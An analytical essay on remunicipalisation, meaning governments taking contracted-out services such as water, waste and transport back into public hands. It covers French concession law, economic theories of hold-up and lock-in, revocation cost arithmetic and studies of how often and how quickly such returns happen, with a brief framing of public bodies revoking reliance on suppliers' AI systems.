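# Taking public services back from contractors, and what it shows about revoking delegation to AI

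## What it means to take a delegated public service back

Governments often hand public services such as water supply, refuse collection or railways to private firms, and some governments later take them back. In delegation, another party performs a public function while the public body stays formally responsible for it. In revocation, the public body ends the delegation and performs the function itself again. A city that replaces one waste firm with another has not revoked the delegation in this sense, because a contractor still does the work. European researchers mostly write about remunicipalisation, the return of a privatised or contracted-out local service to public ownership or operation. American researchers call the return of contracted work reverse contracting, and it is also commonly called insourcing.

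A government can have a clear legal right to revoke a delegation and still be unable to do so. In a concession, a private firm runs a service and pays for investment in it under a long contract. *Article L3136-3 of the French Public procurement code*, for example, lets a public authority end a concession for either sufficiently serious misconduct by the firm or a reason of general interest. French courts do not let the authority give up this right in advance.

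A public body that suddenly cannot keep a service running may award a provisional concession without advertising or competition, provided that the continuity of the service justifies it and the contract lasts no longer than necessary. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, developed this rule, which Boullault (2025) sets out in *Défaillance du concessionnaire et conclusion d'une concession provisoire*. So when an authority lacks the capacity to run a service itself, the legal remedy is to hire another contractor, which keeps the service running but leaves it outside the authority.

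The right to revoke comes from a statute or a contract, and a lawyer can usually establish whether it exists. The capacity to revoke consists of people who can do the work, records and software they can use, money for the changeover, and enough time and political support to finish it. A public body's retained capacity is the staff, knowledge and systems it keeps while someone else runs the service, which allow it to supervise the contractor or step in.

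Capacity is hard to judge until somebody tries, which is why reversed privatisations are worth studying. Lobina, Weghmann and Nicke (2021), in *Water remunicipalisation in Paris, France and Berlin, Germany*, report that local governments had taken back more than 200 water services by March 2015, and the better-documented cases left accounts, audits and court files behind them. (The City of Barcelona and Aqua Publica Europea, the association of Europe's public water operators, commissioned their study, and they write in favour of public operation.)

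This record is biased because it covers only public bodies that thought they could manage without a contractor or had no choice. KPMG's *Remunicipalisation of Water Utilities*, a review on the website of the British water companies' trade body, cites a count of 489 water partnerships that came up for renewal between 1998 and 2001, of which 91% continued as partnerships. KPMG takes this as a sign that most private arrangements have no severe problems. That may be right, but the 91% would also include any city that renewed because it no longer knew how to manage without its contractor.

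### Forms of delegation

Forms of delegation differ in how much a public body hands over. Who owns the assets, who employs the staff and who holds the data all matter if the public body later takes the service back.

The lightest form of delegation is the service contract, in which a public body pays a firm to do a defined task, such as street sweeping or meter reading, usually for a few years. The public body keeps its networks and buildings, but the firm normally brings its own workers and keeps its own work records. A management contract goes further by putting a firm in charge of an existing public organisation. According to the World Bank's guidance for officials, *Structuring Management, Operation and Maintenance Services*, management contracts usually run for two to five years and often pay a fixed fee. The employees usually stay on the public payroll, and the contractor adds a layer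 of managers above them. The World Bank sees this as a problem because staff may keep looking to their public employer for instructions. But that loyalty makes it much easier for the public body to take the service back, since the people who know the work are still there.

Under a lease contract, a private firm runs the service and bears the operating costs, while the public body owns the network and funds major investment. In the French version, the *affermage*, a water operator earns a fixed amount per cubic metre sold, according to the World Bank's *What PPP is Not*. The World Bank's *Leases and Affermage Contracts* gives a typical length of 8 to 15 years. Employees either transfer to the operator or are seconded to it, and seconded workers still have a public job to return to when the contract ends. The operator also maintains the manuals, the operating records and the asset register,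 so at the end of the contract the town owns the pipes, but the operator has compiled the record of where they are and what condition they are in.

Under a concession, the operator must also invest in the service. The authority still owns the assets, but it recovers full rights over them only when the concession ends, typically after 25 to 30 years, according to the World Bank's *Concessions, Build-Operate-Transfer (BOT) and Design-Build-Operate (DBO) Projects*. The firm employs the workforce and usually bills the public directly, so it also holds the customer records. Concession contracts specify results and leave the firm to decide how to achieve them. This lets the authority benefit from a specialist's judgement, but gives it little reason to learn how the work is done. Over 25 years, most of the officials who once knew will have retired.

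In a part-sale, the public body sells some of the shares in the utility and becomes one shareholder among others. The company employs the staff, holds the records and often owns the network. The public body may keep a majority stake, as Berlin did with 50.1% of its water company throughout the private period. But the World Bank's *Joint Ventures and Government Shareholding in Project Companies* warns that board seats do not necessarily give control over operations, or even information about them. Private partners want to run the company day to day without interference, and those with a minority stake may require vetoes or weighted votes. If they also control the subcontractors, they can pay the profits out as fees, leaving no dividend for the public shareholder.

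A full sale, or divestiture, transfers assets, staff and records together. The word delegation fits it poorly, because the government's main remaining control is the licence the company needs to operate. The World Bank's *Full Divestiture and Privatization* plays down the difference from a concession, on the ground that the assets are worth little without the licence and the government can terminate it. The notice periods make this less convincing. The World Bank mentions ten years' notice for terminating a utility's licence without cause in England and Wales, and KPMG gives a minimum of 25 years for water. A government that gave 25 years' notice would leave the takeover to a much later government.

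It is less obvious who owns a service's data than who owns its pipes. In French law, *Article L3132-4* sorts a concession's assets into three general categories. Assets that result from the operator's investment and that the service needs are returnable assets (*biens de retour*), which belong to the public body from the moment they exist unless the contract provides otherwise. The authority may take over a second group when the concession ends, and the rest remain the operator's.

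According to the French government's June 2020 reply to a deputy's written question, the Assemblée nationale's *Statut des bases de données des collectivités territoriales*, a database that results from investment and that the service needs is a returnable asset. It is therefore public property from its creation, unless the contract provides otherwise. Separately, the operator must supply the indispensable data in an open electronic format while the contract is still running, a duty that dates only from a law of October 2016. Where no such rule applies, the public body depends on a reversibility clause, a contract term that specifies what the contractor must hand over at the end, such as data, software, staff and inventories. Neither a statute nor such a clause captures what experienced employees know but have never written down.

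### Routes back

The simplest route is to let the contract expire and not renew it, as Paris did with its water contracts at the end of 2009. Under *Article L3132-5*, returnable assets that the operator has written off during a concession come back to the public body free of charge. Nobody has to prove misconduct, and both sides know the date years ahead, so the public body has time to prepare. The drawback is that a council that becomes unhappy in the third year of a 25-year concession would have to wait another 22 years for it to expire.

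Early termination ends the contract before its term, usually with compensation or litigation. In France, *Article L3136-10* entitles the operator of a concession to compensation for returned assets that it has not yet fully written off, and caps the amount. If a plant would normally outlast the contract, the calculation spreads its cost over the contract's term. For example, if an operator builds a €20 million treatment plant at the start of a 20-year concession and the authority ends the concession after 15 years, equal yearly write-offs leave a quarter of the cost. The authority therefore owes €5 million for the plant, even if it would work for 40 years. Any lost profits that the operator can claim are added to this amount.

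The World Bank notes in a checklist for operating agreements that a right to terminate for convenience, meaning without any fault by the operator, could be difficult for lenders. A public body that wants private finance may therefore have to accept a weaker right to terminate.

A public body that has sold shares or assets has to buy them back, because a sale has no expiry date. In a buyback, the public body has to find the money and, unless the original agreement or a law settles the terms, agree a price with an owner who knows that it wants to buy. Berlin bought out its two private partners this way in 2012 and 2013.

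Sometimes the contractor fails or walks away, and its troubles determine when the authority must act. Railtrack, the private company that owned and ran Britain's railway tracks, went into administration at the government's request, and its assets passed to a new operator. In France, *Article L3136-4* bars an authority from terminating a concession solely because the operator is in receivership, with a narrow exception for cases of automatic termination. The authority may therefore have to let a struggling firm carry on, then find a replacement at short notice if the rescue fails. Of the four routes, this one leaves the least time to rebuild lost capacity, and it is the one to which Boullault's provisional concession applies.

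### Who owns, who works and who understands

People who disagree about the merits of public ownership agree that a change of owner does not by itself change who does the work or who understands it. KPMG's review, which is sceptical of the benefits, found that the returns it studied were rarely a simple switch from private to public hands. Private firms kept doing some work for the utility in all four cities it studied (Paris, Berlin, Atlanta and Budapest), and Berlin kept the utility's management team.

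Lobina and colleagues define remunicipalisation strictly, as full public ownership and control, including day-to-day management, under democratic governance. They separate "transformative" cases, which break with the private operator's practices, from "progressive" ones, in which a public owner continues many of those practices and may still pursue profit. This distinction is mainly about the utility's purpose, which can change completely while the same engineers stay on and provide the expertise. Reformers may complain about such continuity, but it helps managers keep the water running on the day of the handover.

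Refuse collection shows the same thing on a small scale. Imagine a town that has paid a firm to empty its bins for ten years. The town owns the lorries, the firm employs the crews, and a dispatcher at the firm plans the rounds. When the contract expires, the council takes over and the crews move to its payroll, but the dispatcher and the routing software stay with the firm. The crews know their own streets, but nobody at the council knows how the rounds fit together, which lorry can spare an hour when another breaks down, or why the care home is on the Thursday list twice. For some weeks bins go unemptied, even though the town has the lorries and the crews. If the dispatcher had moved and some of the crews had stayed with the firm, the council could probably have hired replacements through an employment agency.

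In this comparison, a public body delegates to AI when it relies on a supplier's AI system to make or prepare decisions, for instance by selecting benefit claims for fraud checks or drafting rulings for an official to sign. The public body stays formally responsible for those decisions. It revokes the delegation when it returns the function to its own officials or moves it to a system it controls. Switching to another supplier's model does not count as revocation, just as hiring a new waste firm does not count as taking waste collection back.

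In each case, four things bear on whether a public body can use its right to revoke:

- **Cost:** any compensation or purchase price, plus the transition costs, which are the one-off expenses of the transfer, such as new computer systems, advisers, temporary contracts and the alignment of staff pay and conditions.
- **Time:** the period from the decision to the day on which the public body can do the job unaided, which may come well after the formal handover.
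- **Knowledge:** what the public body retained, what it can recover from the contractor and what it has to learn again.
- **Political conditions:** who wants the return, who can block it, and whether support lasts long enough to complete it.

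## Why theory expects revocation to be harder than delegation

A public body can usually choose among several firms when it delegates a service, but to take the service back it has to deal with the current contractor. Two economic theories help explain the difference. Transaction-cost economics deals with the costs of making, supervising and changing agreements. Incomplete-contract theory covers who has the right to decide when something happens that a contract does not address. Much of this work is about private firms deciding whether to make or buy a component, so applying it to a city that wants its water service back takes some extrapolation.

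### From many bidders to one supplier

In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz suggested that authorities auction the right to run natural monopolies, which are services such as water supply where a second network would be wasteful. Firms would then compete for the contract instead of for individual customers. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many of the central ideas of transaction-cost theory to the debates of that period. Oliver Williamson took part in those debates, and his *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) called for separating the activities where market methods work fairly well from those that need some form of regulation.

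Williamson explained in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), that after the auction, competition among many bidders can turn into dealings with very few, both during the contract and at renewal. The cause is asset specificity, the degree to which equipment, software or skill loses its value outside one particular relationship. A treatment plant cannot move to another city, and a billing system written around one city's tariffs is of little use elsewhere. Skills can be specific too, often only after the contract starts, as employees learn by doing the job.

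Suppose five firms bid for a town's water contract. None of them knows the network well, so they compete on roughly equal terms. Over the twelve-year contract, the winner learns which mains burst in cold weather and which valves no longer close. At renewal, its four rivals have to guess, and they raise their bids to cover the risk. The town has the same problem if it wants to run the service itself.

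This dependence matters most when circumstances change unexpectedly. A new limit on lead in drinking water, for example, might require work that the contract does not price. Before signing, the town could have asked five firms to quote for the work, but now only one can do it without a long delay. Williamson argues that in such conditions the advantage shifts from a contract to a single owner, who can order the change. Specific assets therefore increase the benefit of taking the service back, but they also increase the cost.

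Dagdeviren and Robertson (2016) criticise Williamson's advice to choose public provision "when all else fails", and dispute that his theory holds universally for the public sector. But a government that agrees with them about when it should run a service could still face a contractor who knows the pipes better than it does.

### What the contract leaves out

No contract for a complex service can cover everything that might happen over 20 years. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because the owner of an asset decides how to use it in situations the contract doesn't cover. Economists call this power a residual control right.

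Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates the idea with a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. The plant cannot cheaply bring in coal from elsewhere, so the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after signing a contract is called hold-up.

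If the plant's owner had bought the mine in advance, he could have ordered its manager to supply the cleaner coal. But Hart adds that owning the mine would help him little if the manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge rise for carrying out the order. The town that owned its refuse lorries but had lost its dispatcher was in much the same position.

A buyer who expects hold-up can try to avoid becoming dependent. In Hart's example, the power plant's owner could build it between several mines and pay more for transport. Williamson notes that a buyer can choose a less specialised design and give up some performance. A city might insist on standard software that other suppliers and its own staff can operate.

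The contractor is also vulnerable, because it cannot move a treatment works once it has built one. A city that could cancel at will might use that threat to force down the price. Compensation rules protect investors against this, but they also make early revocation expensive.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the theory to public services, with prisons as its main example. In its model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality, and the contract cannot specify either. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)*, while effort on quality produces a net gain of *β(i)*. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the manager keeps adding effort until the next unit brings in only 1. The conditions below give that point, with a prime marking the gain or loss from one more unit.

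| | Cost-cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public employee | ½λ[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | ½λβ′(i) = 1 |

The private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without permission. It ignores the damage to quality, *b(e)*, so it cuts too much. It also invests too little in quality, because it has to bargain with the government to get paid for an improvement, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. That stops the excessive cost-cutting but leaves the employee with only part of the reward for any good idea. That part depends on λ, the share of an idea's value that the government would lose by replacing the employee. The lower λ is, the weaker the employee's incentives.

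In this model, private provision always costs less, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision has the clearest advantage when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either quality improvements matter little or the public manager is hard to replace. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* objects that Hart and colleagues assume that public managers are easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control rights and to softer budgets. In either version, a city that takes a service back gains control but should expect to lose some of the contractor's drive to save money. The city cannot easily avoid this loss by promising to leave the managers alone, because a new owner's promise to intervene only when it helps is hard to enforce, as Williamson points out.

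A footnote in Hart and colleagues' paper considers a government that owns a prison but sells the right to operate it for a number of years. The operator then holds the residual control rights for that period. A city can therefore own its pipes throughout a concession and still have to negotiate over matters the contract does not cover. *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (Hart 2003) leaves open how long a contract should last and who should own the asset afterwards, so the model can't be used to determine when a government should take a service back.

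### When revocation pays

On financial grounds alone, a simple rule is to revoke if:

**present value of future savings > compensation + transition costs**

Present value is what future money is worth today. At a discount rate of 4%, €10m paid in a year's time is worth about €9.6m now, and the same sum paid later than that is worth less.

A hypothetical city has ten years left on its water contract and expects to save €10m a year by running the service itself. Those savings have a present value of about €81m. If the transfer costs €30m, revoking the contract saves money only if the city pays the contractor less than about €51m in compensation.

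A lot depends on where the €10m comes from. If all of it is the contractor's profit, full compensation is €81m. With the €30m of transition costs, the city pays €111m to gain €81m, a loss of €30m. If only €6m is the contractor's profit and the other €4m comes from cheaper public borrowing, full compensation falls to about €49m and the city comes out roughly €2m ahead. With full compensation, then, early revocation saves the city money only if it can run the service more cheaply than the contractor by enough to cover the transition costs.

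At expiry, compensation for lost profits falls to zero. If the same €10m a year is at stake over the following ten years, the city spends €30m to gain €81m. This helps explain why most public bodies wait for expiry. *Easier said than done* (Albalate, Bel and Reeves, 2019) reports that 68% of returns followed an expiry and 21% an early termination, in data that a coalition of trade unions and other organisations gathered.

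If the city is certain to take over at expiry anyway, revoking early only brings the €30m forward. Spending it in ten years would cost about €20m in today's money, so revoking early adds about €10m to the cost, and the city could afford compensation of up to about €71m.

Williamson's "remediableness" criterion supports counting transition costs. He presumes an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with a net gain after those costs. Taken alone, this would favour a contractor that had made itself hard to replace, for instance by keeping poor records. Williamson lets critics rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to change are unfair, which seems the right response to that case. The rule also leaves out benefits that don't appear in the accounts, such as democratic control, so a city that cares about them has to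 decide how much it would pay for them.

### How waiting affects the cost

The €30m transition cost will probably change over ten years. Mayol and Saussier (2020), in *Retaking Control of Local Public Services*, observe that municipalities lose knowledge and capabilities when they contract out, which are often difficult to reacquire. As a city's remaining engineers retire, it has to hire and train more people before it can take over, or pay the contractor to stay on for longer. Waiting therefore reduces the compensation the city owes but may increase its transition costs. In the example, the city would owe the contractor nothing at expiry, but if transition costs had risen to €90m by then, it would still lose money over the next ten years by taking the service back.

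Mayol and Saussier suggest that some French municipalities deal with this by taking control in steps. They studied more than 3,700 privately run water services between 2008 and 2018, and divided the price into the firm's part and the part the municipality keeps for investment and supervision. For 120 cubic metres of water a year, renewing a contract reduced the firm's part by about €4 and increased the municipality's by nearly €3, so the total price barely changed. Municipalities that kept a larger part were more likely to take over the service at renewal.

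They infer that these municipalities first took on more responsibility, which helped them acquire the necessary skills. That is plausible, but the price data do not measure skills. The municipality's part of the price could also be high because old pipes need replacing, or because a council has already decided to leave and is preparing for it.

### A believable threat to leave

A city can benefit from being able to take a service back even if it never does. Suppose it could run its water service for €50m a year, and taking the service back when the contract expires would cost €30m. Spread over a ten-year contract at 4%, the €30m is about €3.7m a year. If no rival bids, the contractor can charge up to €53.7m a year before the city would gain by leaving. If the transfer cost €60m, the contractor could charge up to €57.4m. Keeping enough engineers to hold the transfer cost at €30m could therefore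 be worth €3.7m a year to the city, less their salaries. The city gets this benefit only if the contractor believes it would leave.

French water prices fit this account. Chong, Saussier and Silverman (2012), in *Water under the Bridge*, found that, other things being equal, municipalities with fewer than 10,000 residents paid significantly more for water from private operators than for publicly provided water, while larger ones did not. Larger municipalities were also less likely to renew with an operator that charged an excessive price, but in small ones excessive prices made no difference to renewal. In the version published in 2015, Chong and colleagues attribute this to small municipalities' weaker alternatives. The threat to switch is credible, since *Contracting Back Municipal Water Services* counts more than 200 French switches to public management between 1998 and 2014, and a similar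 number in the other direction.

The threat can also do harm. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009) gives the example of a 30-year water contract nearing its end. If renewal is in doubt, the operator has little reason to maintain pipes that somebody else may soon run. If the government signals that it will renew, the operator can let service quality slip. A city that wants to remain free to replace the operator therefore has to inspect the network more closely in the last years of the contract.

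### Keeping control without taking the work back

A city may be able to get most of these benefits without revoking anything. One method is mixed delivery, in which the public body does part of the work itself and contracts out the rest. Bel, Hebdon and Warner (2018), in *Beyond privatization and cost savings*, describe how this gives a government its own costs to compare with the contractor's, puts pressure on its own staff, and prevents a private monopoly. They cite a study of Barcelona's mixed bus system, which found that private operation cost more than public operation and that competition for the contracts helped reduce costs. They also cite American research in which mixed delivery made contract reversals less common. This may be because the public part of the service keeps the contractor in check, so fewer governments feel the need to take the work back.

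Regular re-tendering is another method. *Contract Renewal in Urban Water Services, Incumbent Advantage, and Market Concentration* examines 215 Spanish tenders from 2008 to 2019 and finds that a change of operator was more likely when more firms bid and when the authority ran the tender transparently. Unlike in France, large municipalities did not clearly benefit from their size. If anything, the estimates suggest that size favoured the existing operator, so bargaining power may depend on more than population.

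Re-tendering works badly when few firms bid, and Bel and colleagues consider most local government markets uncompetitive. Formica (2010) gives reasons why tenders for Italian local services fail, including collusion, the incumbent's advantage and investments that cannot be transferred to a new operator. The outcome can also be as hard to interpret as the renewals that KPMG cited. Jardine (2025) points out that repeated contracts with one firm may reflect lock-in, as transaction-cost economics would suggest, or cooperation built through informal agreements.

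Even a competitive tender may only replace one contractor with another, which does little to rebuild the city's own knowledge. Mixed delivery preserves that knowledge only if the work can be divided and the public part covers the skills the city would need to take over the rest. A city that runs two of its ten bus depots employs its own drivers, schedulers and mechanics. A water treatment works is much harder to divide, and a city that only reads the meters learns very little about treating water.

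## Databases and statistical studies: how often, how long, why and at what price

The longest data series on how often governments take work back comes from the United States. Since 1982, the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), a professional body for local government managers, has asked cities and counties who provides each of 65 to 70 services, from street repair to child care. *Lessons Learned from ICMA's Alternative Service Delivery Surveys* (Warner, 2017) compares the answers from 2007 and 2012. Between those years, local governments kept 49% of service delivery in public hands, left 30% with outside providers, newly contracted out 11% and took back 10%. They therefore took back about a quarter of the 40% that had been under contract in 2007.

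Reversals were more common around the turn of the century. Clifton, Warner and colleagues (2021), in *Re-municipalization of public services*, put them at 18% of service delivery between 1997 and 2002, 12% between 2002 and 2007, and 10–11% since. In 2004, Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner saw these reversals mainly as managers' reaction to disappointing results. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and Outsourcing*, found that, across 67 services, insourcing roughly equalled new outsourcing from 2002 to 2007. The share of service delivery that American governments handled entirely with their own employees rose from 50% in 1997 to 59% in 2002, then fell back to 50% by 2012.

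A quarter in five years is less striking than it seems, because the surveys include services that are easy to take back, such as vehicle towing, which a town can replace with a truck and two drivers. They also include contracts with non-profit bodies and other local governments. Governments reversed for-profit contracts about twice as often as contracts with each other. Some of the apparent changes may only mean that a different manager filled in the form.

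The figure for French drinking water appears to be much lower. *Contracting Back Municipal Water Services* counted 200 or more switches to public management between 1998 and 2014. According to Mayol and Saussier (2021), in *Contract Renewals, Prices and Deprivatizations*, France has 12,450 drinking water services, private operators run 30% of them, and the average contract lasts just under 13 years. If those figures held throughout the period, about 4,900 contracts came up for renewal and roughly 4% of them ended in public management. This rough estimate is consistent with the 91% renewal rate that KPMG cites for American water partnerships.

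Asset specificity probably explains part of the gap between 4% and a quarter. According to Clifton and colleagues' summary, Gradus, Schoute and Budding (2019) studied twelve services in twenty Dutch municipalities and found that services with highly specific assets were less likely to change hands.

### The main international database

Most international counts come from the Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy organisation in Amsterdam that supports public ownership. Its 2015 count covered only water and found 235 returns to public management by March of that year, nearly half of them in France. *Reclaiming Public Services* (Kishimoto and Petitjean, 2017) extended the search to all local services and listed 835 cases. TNI's *The Future is Public* put the total at 1,408 by October 2019. The University of Glasgow, which now runs the database with TNI under the name Public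 Futures, reported 1,451 verified cases in February 2021. The latest figure, from the EU research portal CORDIS, is more than 1,700 cases in 79 countries by September 2025.

Clifton and colleagues classify 143 of the 835 cases in the 2017 report as new public services rather than returns, often energy companies newly founded by German municipalities. The database also covers national and regional governments. In *Extent and dynamics of the remunicipalisation of public services*, Albalate, Bel and Reeves keep only local services that a private operator had previously run, which leaves 1,052 returns between 2000 and 2023.

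| | Water | Energy | Waste | Health and social care | Transport | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 21 | 175 | 12 | 20 | 1 | 28 | 257 |
| France | 116 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 25 | 168 |
| Spain | 39 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 2 | 49 | 117 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 1 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 66 | 105 |
| United States | 75 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 91 |
| All countries | 333 | 208 | 94 | 91 | 57 | 269 | 1,052 |

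Even these cases vary in how much the municipality took back. In a review of 25 articles, also covered in the summary by Clifton and colleagues, Voorn, van Genugten and van Thiel found that most services returned to a municipally owned company rather than a city department. Such a company is publicly owned but may keep commercial aims and methods. Desmaris and Van de Velde found that 80% of the returns in French urban transport so far have gone to local public companies.

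The database misses many returns. It has 116 French water cases for 2000–2023, while *Contracting Back Municipal Water Services* found 200 or more in a shorter period. The gap is probably much wider in the United States. Suppose 500 American governments answered both the 2007 and the 2012 survey, and each provided 20 of the services. A reversal rate of 10% would mean 1,000 returns in five years, while the database has 91 American cases in 24 years. Most of the missing returns presumably involved small contracts that ended without a campaign or a newspaper report.

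The compilers' views may also affect which cases they find. Trade unions from Armenia to Portugal, among others, helped Kishimoto and Petitjean identify nearly 100 of their cases. The publishers of the 2020 book, which Kishimoto, Steinfort and Petitjean edited, include public-sector unions from Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway. Their involvement gives no reason to doubt that the listed returns happened, and TNI had 22 researchers check the 2019 data. But a union that fought for a return is more likely to report it than a council that considered one, saw the cost and renewed the contract. The database is therefore a useful source of cases, but researchers can't use it to work out what proportion of attempts succeed.

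The database is also a doubtful guide to trends. Albalate and colleagues show returns rising from 25 in 2008 to a peak of 105 in 2016, then falling to 8 in 2023. They conclude that remunicipalisation was more of a hype than a trend. Reporting delays may explain some of the fall, although Albalate and colleagues think the 2023 figure is reasonably accurate because the network of contributors has grown. TNI and its partners may also have searched hardest while preparing the 2017 and 2020 reports, and so found more of the returns from those years.

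Where data cover every municipality, they don't clearly show the earlier rise either. In German waste collection, about 10% of arrangements switched between 2003 and 2009, but only about 5% did between 2009 and 2015, when the database shows returns growing fast. Dutch waste collection also had far fewer changes of provider after 2010. Clifton and colleagues, who report both findings, argue that nobody can yet say whether returns are increasing internationally. Both findings cover only waste collection, however, and the growth in the database came largely from water and energy.

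### From decision to takeover

In *Easier said than done*, Albalate and colleagues use the 2017 database to study what happens after a government decides to take a service back. For 834 decisions from 2000 to mid-2017, they record whether the government carried out the decision and how many years it took. By their count, governments had carried out 54%, in an average of 1.25 years. Most of these took less than two years, and the slowest took eight.

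| Service | Decisions | Completed | Average years to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 310 | 89% | 1.57 |
| Health | 37 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Education | 11 | 64% | 0.75 |
| Transport | 38 | 55% | 1.26 |
| Waste | 29 | 46% | 0.93 |
| Other local services | 140 | 45% | 0.70 |
| Water | 269 | 17% | 1.14 |

(The text of the working paper gives 346 energy decisions, but this is the number for Germany in all sectors. The sector figures add up to 834 only if energy has 310, as in the paper's own chart.)

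The study uses logistic regression to separate the influence of the service from that of the country or the period. This method estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the odds of completion when the others are held constant. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a completion rate of 54% means odds of 54 to 46, or about 1.17.

In the study, the odds of completion for network services are half those for other services (odds ratio 0.50). For an otherwise average decision, this would lower the chance of completion from 54% to about 37%. Personal services, such as health, education and school catering, have an odds ratio of 3.4, which would raise the chance to about 80%. These results fit the theory that assets specific to a service make it hard to take back.

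The result for networks is weaker than it looks, because the category combines energy and water, the sectors with the highest and lowest completion rates. Their combined rate is about 56%, slightly above the 52% for everything else. Network decisions look harder to complete only after the regression controls for country, since most of the energy decisions were in Germany, where governments completed a far larger share of their decisions than elsewhere. The table mainly shows a very low completion rate for water.

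Even that rate is hard to believe. It implies that in mid-2017 governments had decided to take back more than 220 water services but had not yet done so. Yet the later overview by Albalate and colleagues lists only 18 such cases across all sectors at the beginning of 2024. It is also suspicious that governments had supposedly completed only 31% of the decisions made before 2009 but 59% of those made later, although they had had much more time to carry out the older ones. The most likely explanation is that the 2017 database often lacked a completion date, especially for older water cases, and that the study counted those cases as unfinished.

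If so, the 54% is not a success rate, and some of the regression results may reflect record-keeping, such as the finding that the odds of completion roughly tripled after the 2008 financial crisis. Because so many of the French cases are in water, record-keeping may also affect the finding that countries with a German legal tradition completed far more decisions than those with a French one. Albalate and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most recent decisions, which might not have had time to finish, and their main results held, but this does not address missing dates for older cases. The published version, *Are we there yet?* (2022), reports the same main findings and adds that Africa and Asia are under-represented.

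The durations are more trustworthy, because they come only from decisions with a recorded completion. The study analyses them with a negative binomial regression, a method for counts (here, whole years) that vary more than simpler count models allow. Returns of network services took about 1.9 times as long as others (a coefficient of 0.62 on a logarithmic scale), or about 1.7 times as long with more controls. Returns of personal services took about 40% less time than others. Each additional million inhabitants was associated with a roughly 10% shorter return time.

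Returns took 0.52 years on average for early terminations and 1.38 years for expiries, and were fastest, at 0.48 years, when a private owner sold its shares or withdrew. These figures don't show that termination is easier, because the delay for an expiry includes the time left on the contract. If a council decides in January 2010 not to renew a contract that ends in December 2011, the study records a delay of about two years, however smoothly the changeover goes. After a termination, the council needs a replacement at once. The study measures the delay only until the government has carried out its decision, so the averages probably leave out much of the time before the new staff can do the job unaided.

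Albalate and colleagues find no sign that governments learned to take services back faster, since later returns were no quicker than earlier ones. Governments did complete more of their decisions over time, which Albalate and colleagues count as learning in the working paper, but missing dates could again explain this. It would not be surprising if speed had not improved, since a city usually takes back its water service only once, and the people who learned most from the last return work for a different city.

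The working paper's split between expiry (68%) and early termination (21%, or 132 cases) depends heavily on German energy, which accounts for more than 64% of the expiries. German municipalities grant electricity and gas companies fixed-term rights to use public streets for their networks, and these rights regularly expire. Without those cases, expiry may be only slightly more common than early termination, at about 43% against 37%, assuming that no German energy contract ended early. Two-thirds of the terminations were in water.

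### Why governments take services back

High prices lead some places to take services back from contractors, mainly those large enough to respond, as Chong and colleagues found in French water. Political ideology did not seem to matter there.

In the United States, too, larger governments were more likely to report that they had taken work back, as were urban and professionally managed ones. These results come from Warner and Aldag's analysis of a 2017 survey of 2,296 local governments, as summarised by Clifton and colleagues. The governments that took work back had also studied privatisation and taken steps to make it succeed, so their managers seem to have been trying out different arrangements more than turning against contractors. Unionisation and political interests did not distinguish these governments from the rest, which is notable because unions have contributed so much to the main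 database.

The reasons for reversals in the 2012 ICMA survey included poor service quality, insufficient savings and difficulty monitoring the contractor. Governments with such complaints often have no better firm to switch to. In Warner's figures from a 2012 survey of 162 city managers, the average number of alternative providers was about one for water, 1.3 for public transport and fewer than three for waste collection. Where the only other firm is no better, a government may have to take the work back to get rid of a bad contractor.

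Studies of political motives disagree, partly because they use different methods. Regressions usually find a small effect. Gradus and Budding found that ideology had a small influence on whether Dutch municipalities took back waste collection. Their later study with Dijkgraaf, which covered most Dutch municipalities from 1998 to 2018, found that conservative liberal councillors favoured privatisation and municipal companies. In 141 Spanish municipalities between 2011 and 2016, the wish for greater efficiency was the main influence on decisions to take services back. Municipalities were also more likely to do so before an election, after a change from a conservative to a progressive government, or in the year after the discovery of political corruption.

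Politics plays a larger role in studies based on interviews. Desmaris and Van de Velde asked officials why French towns had taken back their public transport. The end of the operator's contract was a trigger in every case, but the elected politicians' main motives were political. Albalate and colleagues summarise this work and a study of the German district of Ilm-Kreis by Paul, who argues that surveys of government officials miss companies, campaigners and the local setting. That seems right, although cases that attract researchers are often unusually political. In *From pragmatic to politicized?*, Hannah and McDonald (2021) find that many returns of American water services to public control were about savings and service quality, but they also find some signs of the ideological conflict common elsewhere.

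Albalate and Bel surveyed 97 Spanish municipalities about 17 services and found that technical staff favoured private management more than politicians of either left or right did. The staff were also keener on reform in general, whether that meant privatising a service or taking it back. A council that votes to take a service back may therefore depend on officials who would have preferred to keep the contractor.

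There is only weak evidence that lack of money drives governments to take services back. In the American survey, governments under fiscal stress were no more likely to do so. Dutch municipalities with high debts looked for new ways of providing waste collection, but these could be more private or more public. The strongest evidence is the timing of the cases in the database. Albalate and colleagues count 141 decisions from 2000 to 2008 and 566 from 2009 to 2016. The financial crisis may have weakened contractors, causing more of them to fail, and it also made people more sceptical of private firms. However, TNI also searched more intensively for cases in those years, and the numbers alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

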